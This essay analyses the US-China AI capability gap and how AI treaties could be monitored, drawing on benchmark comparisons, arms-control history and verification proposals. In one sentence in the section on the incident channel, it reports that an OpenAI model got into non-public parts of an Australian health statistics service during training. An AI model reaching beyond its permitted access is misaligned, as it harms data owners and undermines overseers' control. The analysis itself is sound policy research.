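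A percentage-point gap in test scores means little unless we know how hard the tests were. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap of that size could correspond to a lag of several months if most of the tests were easy for both countries' models.

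CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (Stanford problems) | 98% | 95% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 93% |
| Fixing real software problems | 75% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 42% | 80% |
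| Building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw | 21% | 57% |

In mathematics the Chinese model appears slightly better, but both models score so close to the maximum that the difference means nothing. On the last two tests the Chinese model scores about half as high as its rival, or lower. Small choices by the tester also affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking about equal to one released four months earlier.

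Even a single model can have many different gaps. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured its lag in several ways:

| Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
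| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to everyday tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese models do well. Epoch's index uses an exam method similar to CAISI's and accounts for how hard each test is. The first four rows measure the backward gap, which is how long ago American models performed as well as Kimi K3 does now. The last row estimates the forward gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to perform as well as the best American one. scaling01's 90 per cent range for the forward gap is about 9 to 14 months. The forward gap can be much longer than the backward one if the leader has just made a large jump. A laggard needs to know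 the forward gap to decide whether it still has time to catch up, but that gap is harder to estimate.

According to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it weaker, at least at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. The testers' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on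 a single set of tests.

In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, noted that this was only five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Exploit-building is one skill among many, so the developer's report does not contradict scaling01's forecast for overall ability. But a government that had used the July results to judge the danger to its networks would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

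*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI's testers found GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on narrow hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, but UK AISI did not think the narrower gap could be used to predict whether these models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump.

The gap looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. News reports vary more. In September, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Associated Press, 2026) described a narrowing gap, and ten weeks later *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The more careful tests of 2026 mostly put the backward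 gap between four and eight months. These estimates could easily be off by two or three months in either direction, and any figure may hold only until the next major release.

### Why a large gap in chips can be a small gap in months

Better training methods partly explain why Chinese models are only months behind, even if Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Suppose the leader trains a model with 14 times as much computing power as the laggard has, roughly the ratio between the two sites. The laggard can match that model once better methods have cut the computing power it needs by a factor of 14. This takes about 29 months at the lowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a threefold saving each year, and about 8 months at the highest, a 60-fold saving. The wait is shorter if the laggard also buys or rents more chips, and longer if it cannot learn the new methods.

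Chips also matter after training because, as scaling01 points out, they determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast. Two countries whose models have the same test score could therefore have very different amounts of AI at work. Neither the score of a single copy nor the number of months by which one country trails the other shows how much AI each could use in a crisis.

### Demonstrations and unreleased models

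A developer can also reveal its strength by publicly using its AI to do something no machine has done before. Proving a long-standing mathematical conjecture is an unusually good signal, because others can check the proof and a weaker system could not have produced it. But the proof shows only the minimum the system can do in one field. Unless the developer explains, outsiders do not know how many other problems the system failed to solve, how much computing it used or how much people helped. The proof remains evidence of what the developer could do on that date, but it no longer shows who is ahead once a rival can do the same.

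Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 also demonstrated the model's skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of it since 24 February. For those six weeks, a foreign government judging American AI by the models on sale would have underestimated it, unless it had spies in the company. Even after the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so Chinese officials could read about the model but could not test it as they could a public one. CAISI tested it with some of the model's safeguards switched off and published scores in July.

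Mythos Preview's lead over public models lasted only weeks or a few months, at least in some areas. In May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 71 per cent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 69 per cent for Mythos Preview. Secrecy could give a longer lead in future if, as Delaney expects, developers keep their best models internal for longer. In July scaling01 already suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities.

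Secret models can make both sides overconfident. Suppose public tests show a five-month gap. The leader has a secret model one and a half months ahead of its public ones, and the laggard has one four months ahead of its own, so the true gap is two and a half months. If each side counts its own secret model and assumes the other has none, the leader believes it is six and a half months ahead and the laggard believes it is only one month behind. Sensible governments would allow for a rival's secret models, but they have little evidence about how advanced those models are.

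The United States, which leads China in AI, currently has an advantage in learning about its rival's capabilities because Chinese companies release so many of their models openly. However, the House Homeland Security Committee notes that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, American officials would lose some of their best evidence about Chinese AI.

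### Training methods and distillation

Training methods are harder to observe than models, since a government learns about them mainly from published papers, people who change jobs, leaks and spies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing resources and the performance of Huawei's systems in unusual detail. The same analysts tried to work out whether another company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claimed. Outsiders may see the finished model and still disagree about how its developer made it.

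A secret national programme would be difficult to rule out. Barnett thinks governments might refuse to let inspectors into classified research even if they had nothing to hide. But because few people can advance the frontier, he thinks rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into government work. Watching for such disappearances would no longer help if AI systems could do the research.

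The test scores of Chinese models are also hard to interpret because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. Its investigation drew on a September 2026 joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

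It is less clear how much distillation has helped China. The committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, while scaling01 attributes at least some of the progress to distillation but considers the full extent unknown.

Tests can show what a distilled model can do and how it compares with other models, but not whether its developer could have reached that level without a stronger model to learn from. Distillation may also help more with some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 is much worse at building exploits than its general scores would predict.

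scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation might explain this, but so might training aimed at well-known tests, luck, or the fact that it is easier to repeat what others have already done.

The American and Chinese governments could accept the same test scores and still disagree about whether the gap between them will widen. Washington may think that distillation explains most of China's progress and expect the gap to grow when American companies block the practice, while Beijing may give its own engineers most of the credit and expect to keep catching up. Each would then have a reason to hold out for better terms.

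### Military use

Governments know least about how rivals' armed forces use AI. They may pick up clues from purchases, exercises and intercepted messages, but nobody publishes test scores for war planning. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study estimates that Chinese AI is 3 to 12 months behind. It judges that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and military planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. The models it discusses include Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which newer versions had replaced by the time the translation appeared in September.

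Cyberattacks are especially hard to assess. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already compromised its systems. No one can put a sensible margin of error on an estimate that leaves out this possibility. The attacker cannot be sure of its advantage either, because the victim may discover the intrusion and end it at any time.

### Do governments know their own position?

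In the bargaining models, a leading state knows its own strength, but AI companies know about new capabilities before their governments do. Anthropic's staff knew what Mythos Preview could do before the public did. Each American company also knows its own unreleased models better than its competitors', so perhaps nobody has a complete view of the most advanced American AI.

The US government's CAISI must assess both American and foreign AI and is the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to its parent agency, NIST. Its tests of Mythos Preview show that it can learn more about a model than the public can. But officials struggle to track how AI is used outside laboratories. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Beijing may know more about its own companies through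 state investors, though companies that want state money have a reason to overstate their progress.

Officials also have to decide what their country's position in AI depends on. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that the United States has bet on having the best models and could lose ground to cheaper, open ones. The American study that Huxiu translated found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. CAISI found smaller differences. On seven tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than an American model of similar ability. China may also find it easier to power its data centres. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) describe an expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap with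 the United States.

A country could have the best model but fewer customers or less spare electricity than its rivals. Even a country that led in all three might be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Governments that agree on how their models rank may therefore still disagree about which country is stronger.

### Which assumption fits best today

Private information is whatever the two governments could settle by pooling everything that they and their companies know. Whatever would remain unsettled is shared uncertainty. The United States is already publicly known to have more AI computing power and better released models. Private information includes recent training methods, military uses and the strength of unreleased models. Recent experience suggests that secrets about models are usually worth weeks or months of progress.

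Even if the two governments pooled all of this information, they would not know whether a lead of five or seven months would grow into a decisive strategic advantage, disappear with the next Chinese release, or matter less than electricity and cheap models. Shared uncertainty is therefore the closest of the three assumptions for a deal about the long-term outcome, though the two sides may estimate different odds if they disagree about distillation. Private information fits a short crisis better, because a hidden hacking ability could decide the result. It would also fit long-term deals better if AI began to speed up its own development, because a model that a company had kept secret for a few months could then be worth years of progress.

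## Why information that reassures can also expose

A government could in principle prove that it is obeying an AI treaty without revealing whether it is ahead. In practice, inspectors would also see things that would help a rival in a conflict. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing on the settlement that their arms would have produced anyway. A state that lets inspectors go wherever they like can prove that it is not building weapons. This would address the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely allow these inspections.

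### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A watches state B, which could arm. B promises not to arm, and in return A gives it a larger share of what they are disputing. The deal needs enough openness to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather use what it has learned to attack B or outbuild it. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

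Sometimes A can see enough from outside, using satellites and spies. A deal without inspections is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | How much a state values next year compared with this year | 0.9 |
| *λ* | Chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| *τ* | Chance that A notices a year of secret work that has not succeeded | 0.2 |
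| *S* | What a deal saves the two states in total | 1.5 |
| *W* | What B could get by fighting once it has the weapon | 8 |
| *V* | What B gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | 3.5 |
| *k* | Cost to B of a year of secret work | 0.1 |

The left side is what B risks by cheating, which is the savings from the deal multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain from the weapon, minus the cost of the work. In the example, the two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, or 10 over all future years. Without a deal, A would attack at once, leaving itself with 5 and B with 3.5. The left side is then 0.49 and the right side 0.71, so B would cheat. To deter B, A would need about a 41 per cent chance of noticing, twice the chance its satellites and spies give it.

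If inspectors could see only whether B was arming, B would have no reason to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, A would discover a breach as soon as it began and could respond as well as if A had never signed.

But inspectors can also show A where B is vulnerable. Suppose that each ten percentage points they add to A's chance of noticing that B is arming also shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A. B can always expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 4.3 to it, so a deal can leave A with at most 5.7. If A could get more than that by attacking, no division will satisfy both.

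| Value shifted to A per ten points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 45% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 51% | 56% | Barely |
| 0.3 | 61% | 44% | No |

In the last row, A needs at least a 61 per cent chance of noticing, but B is unsafe if that chance exceeds 44 per cent. No level of openness suits both, although a deal would save them a combined 1.5. The cause is a commitment problem, because A cannot bind itself to ignore what its inspectors learn.

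The model assumes that both states already know how strong they are, so it leaves out one possible benefit of exposure. Inspections might also calm A by showing that B is weaker than A had feared.

### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and some of what remained was discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

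Inspections could have settled the matter, but the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to house weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the office that hid the weapons programmes, which also ran his personal security.

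Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to establish because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have kept up the pressure even after perfect inspections. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction better support the narrower claim that fear of exposure can make a state that has stopped its programmes behave like one that is cheating. An AI developer's refusal to open a data centre could be just as hard to interpret.

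### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked such limits. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspection could work, as even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted.

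Britain refused inspection because it would have revealed how weak British forces were. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and British ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw the state of their forces. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

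Of Coe and Vaynman's cases, the British one is closest to the question of whether to reveal who is ahead in AI. Britain was hiding its relative strength from a friend as well as from possible enemies. A government that had exaggerated its AI capabilities to reassure allies would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

### A sensor at the factory gate

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it thought that only unrestricted inspections could ensure full Soviet disclosure. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, while the United States would gain more background information because Soviet society was so closed.

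An appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* compares a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers with the later SALT I agreement. The freeze required inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and that American officials privately did not want either. By the time of SALT I, satellites could count launchers reliably but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The freeze failed partly because of the trade-off between reassurance and exposure, but also because the Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it there.

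The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. Soviet political leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder and incompetence.

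One Soviet factory remained a problem because it could produce both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles were identical. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by the size of the second stage, without anyone opening the canister. The Soviets remained wary even after the treaty took effect, and later complained that the device was recording images a few centimetres larger than agreed.

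Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history. The figure is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused, since some talks in these settings succeeded and others had several reasons to fail.

### What inspectors would learn from a data centre

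Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI, along with Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's related work on two features of a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how far it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines what else inspectors will see.

Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from other activities, so they are relatively easy to limit. Biotechnology is harder to limit because a fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Nuclear technology falls in between. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, but an inspector there learns little about the country's army, and many states have accepted such inspections.

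Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology because they are easy to find, but the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Smaller projects would be harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

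To check that a declared training run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. Daley warns that a rival could learn from the answers how fast the monitored country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Much of this bears directly on relative capability, so two governments that had agreed to disclose only their compliance could end up revealing something about which of them is ahead.

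Better analysis makes this exposure harder to prevent. A series of brief compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and data on electricity use. It can also store the reports and study them again later with more capable AI. A government deciding what to release therefore has to guess what future systems could infer from it.

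Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears such inferences will release less data, which will leave its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty will use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which will make the first state more fearful. His argument rests mainly on nuclear history, so it is uncertain how strong this cycle would be in AI.

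Even if monitoring exposed no secrets, it would not appeal to a leading state that expected a lasting monopoly, because advance warning of its training runs would help the lagging state respond. The leading state might be more interested in monitoring if it learned that its lead was likely to be temporary.

### How long there is to respond

Detecting a breach is useful only if the other side still has time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this time changes during an agreed pause in AI development. In the main example, the laggard is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. That is twice its original lag, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

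Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a later breach succeeds faster even though the capability gap has not changed. If the laggard broke the pause after two years, it would need less than six months to catch up.

Gan assumes that each country values keeping the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1, and a secret breakout that its rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. With these values, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, countries need more monitoring to reach that chance.

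| Months into the pause | Months left to respond to a breach | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches this limit after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the pause could last until about month 32, and if it were twice as expensive, the countries would never agree to pause. A leader that took two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach could rely on the pause only until month 10.9.

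A smaller capability gap leaves less time for a pause. If the laggard relies entirely on its own research, the minimum gap for a pause to be workable even at the start is 4.9 months when the laggard has a quarter of the leader's computing power, 7.3 months when it has half, and 11.6 months when the two have equal computing power. Recent tests mostly put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so on these assumptions, whether a pause would work could depend on the difference in computing power.

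States with nearly equal AI capabilities have the most to gain from agreeing to share the future while neither knows who will win, but they also have the least time to catch each other cheating. The insurance argument leaves out this second point. If the states were exactly level, any secret progress would immediately put the cheating state ahead, so a pause could work only if a small lead were not decisive.

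Gan's payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The standard for deterrence is also low, because a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. More monitoring usually exposes more secrets, so including this exposure would probably make the pause end earlier.

### Showing results without showing methods

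A government can tell a rival how much progress it has made without revealing its methods. During the Second World War, the United States kept both its atomic bomb project and the methods it used secret. An AI developer can instead publish a test score or a mathematical proof while keeping its training methods secret.

Sharing methods is riskier for a leader than sharing results, because it can narrow the capability gap. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the laggard lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Publishing methods would speed up that spread and leave the leader less time to respond to a breach.

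A developer that discloses an achievement shows that the goal is within reach, which may help a rival choose what to work on. The developer may also have to expose its methods to make its claims credible. To prove how much computing power a training run took, for example, it might have to hand over records that also show how it trains its models.

### Answering one question and no others

The sensor at the Soviet factory gate showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed little else. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors could also tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, but AI has no comparable test that detects a dangerous system before it does harm. Researchers can look for signs of danger inside a model, but their methods are not yet good enough for all experts to agree on whether it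 is dangerous.

Some narrower questions may be easier to answer. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants a prospective partner to trust an AI system's conclusion about a new drug without seeing the molecule. A government might similarly prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without showing how it trained the model.

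Such proofs are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single answer from a model with billions of parameters can take hundreds of seconds. It proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the developer commits to a full record of the calculation, which it then cannot alter, and the checker asks to see a few randomly chosen parts. This gives less certainty than a full proof and reveals those parts to the checker.

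Another approach is confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip processes data that outsiders cannot read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that this may be highly suitable for checking AI treaties. But a government may not trust chips that its rival designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that both sides can check it later. Someone would still have to work out whether the recording showed a breach.

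Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes, so it cannot show that a country has no other data centres. Governments would still need satellites, chip records or physical inspections to find any others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as practical today, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The answers themselves also reveal information. Suppose a rival knows only that a country has between zero and a million chips. If it can ask whether the number is above a figure of its choice, each answer can halve the range, and ten answers can narrow it to a span of about a thousand chips. Daley therefore wants governments to test how much they would reveal if a rival asked many questions and combined the answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited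 tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole treaty could withstand a hostile state.

Governments could let a third party see everything and report only whether each side was complying, instead of relying on cryptography. Coe and Vaynman say this would remove the trade-off in principle. But a state might suspect the third party of bias, or fear that its rival had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

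An AI system could replace the third party, examining the sensitive data and reporting only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in June 2025, estimated that this was one to four years away. It warned that a model capable of the work might not be trustworthy, and that such models would need to become harder to manipulate.

Some treaty designers want governments to receive the evidence unfiltered by an intermediary. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the technical body would pass on everything it collected, including inspection results and monitoring data, to governments doing their own checks. Those governments would not have to take the body's word that a rival was complying, but they would also see whatever else the data revealed.

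## Which disclosures and joint estimates would help a deal

Governments can decide what to disclose, to whom and when, so they may be able to keep some of the benefits and avoid some of the harm. The United States and China have begun to exchange information about AI. So far they have chosen subjects that do not require them to agree on who is ahead.

### What the existing channels reveal

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November",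 while Beijing used the term AI and promised one "in November".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that both questions were still unanswered, and that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert.

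The reporting threshold matters because an alert can reveal how capable a model is. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. If Washington had to report such an incident to Beijing, the alert would also reveal an unreleased American model's capabilities. With a higher threshold, Beijing would learn less about American models, but it might hear nothing until an accident that looked like an attack. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

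Each side has hinted at what it wants to discuss. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two countries define what counts as a major risk and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

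The United States and China could narrow their disagreements about relative capability by running the same tests, even if nobody published a ranking. When American officials and DeepSeek chose their own tests for the same model, their estimates of its lag differed by six months. However, developers could train their models on any test that both sides knew in advance.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's report of his account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in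 the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month.

Two states can pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI without knowing which of them is ahead, because both make the same commitment and it does not limit how capable their systems become. But compliance is hard to check. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

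The two leaders still disagree on broader rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sceptics of disclosure would expect this reluctance from a government that knows it is ahead. Yet Trump agreed to the alert channel at the Shenzhen summit, so knowing it is ahead does not seem to stop a government from making modest agreements.

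Two international scientific bodies also avoid ranking states. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. About 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to advise on it. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which does not cover military uses. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, in February 2026 over American objections. Both can warn rival governments of a common danger, but they rely mainly on published evidence and so might be slow to notice a danger in an unreleased model.

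### Briefings, open research and audits

Other proposals would reveal much more.

| Disclosure | Who learns what | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal briefings | The rival government learns where data centres are and what internal systems can do | Less bluffing and overconfidence | The laggard may learn that it is about to lose |
| Total research transparency | Everyone learns the methods | Less reason to race for secret methods | Less time to respond to a hidden project |
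| Third-party audits | The auditor sees sensitive data and the rival receives a verdict | Believable answers with less exposure | The auditor may be biased or infiltrated |

Barnett suggests reciprocal briefings to build the diplomatic foundation for a later verification system and to help each government judge whether its rival is close to building catastrophically dangerous AI. He thinks governments would need this information to decide when to restrain development together.

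A rival would learn more from a report on a government's internal AI systems than from disclosure of its large data centres, which satellites can already find, but would have little reason to believe the report. The government could make it more credible by letting the rival choose some tasks and watch the system attempt them. Such a demonstration is better at exposing exaggerated claims than at finding a secret lead, because a government could show an older system to appear weaker than it is.

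Briefings could also make governments more secretive. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A government that saw the briefings as a step towards limits would have a reason to omit some of its chips from the first briefing.

AI 2040, a plan from July 2026 for a US-China deal to make AI development safe, goes much further. Its preferred proposal is total research transparency, which would make public almost all the algorithms, code and experiments behind frontier AI. Model weights and some training data would stay inside data centres that both governments monitor. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models.

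To keep the weights inside a data centre, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. The limit alone would not be enough, because Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which could leave at that speed in less than 12 days.

The plan also describes a more restrained version, in which researchers work behind a security barrier alongside American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would report on the systems' capabilities, in effect producing joint estimates, and both governments would approve what left the site. The plan gives a very rough guess that 47 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak, mostly through what researchers remembered when they left, compared with 67 per cent under total transparency.

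Total transparency would reveal the capability gap and could also narrow it, because laggards could copy the leader's methods. This would reassure a laggard that feared permanent defeat, and companies would have less reason to race for methods they could not keep secret. But a hidden project could copy the methods too. AI 2040 accepts this risk because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than hidden projects. It expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to object, and acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. Because this transparency would be part of a US-China deal, it could not help the two governments reach one.

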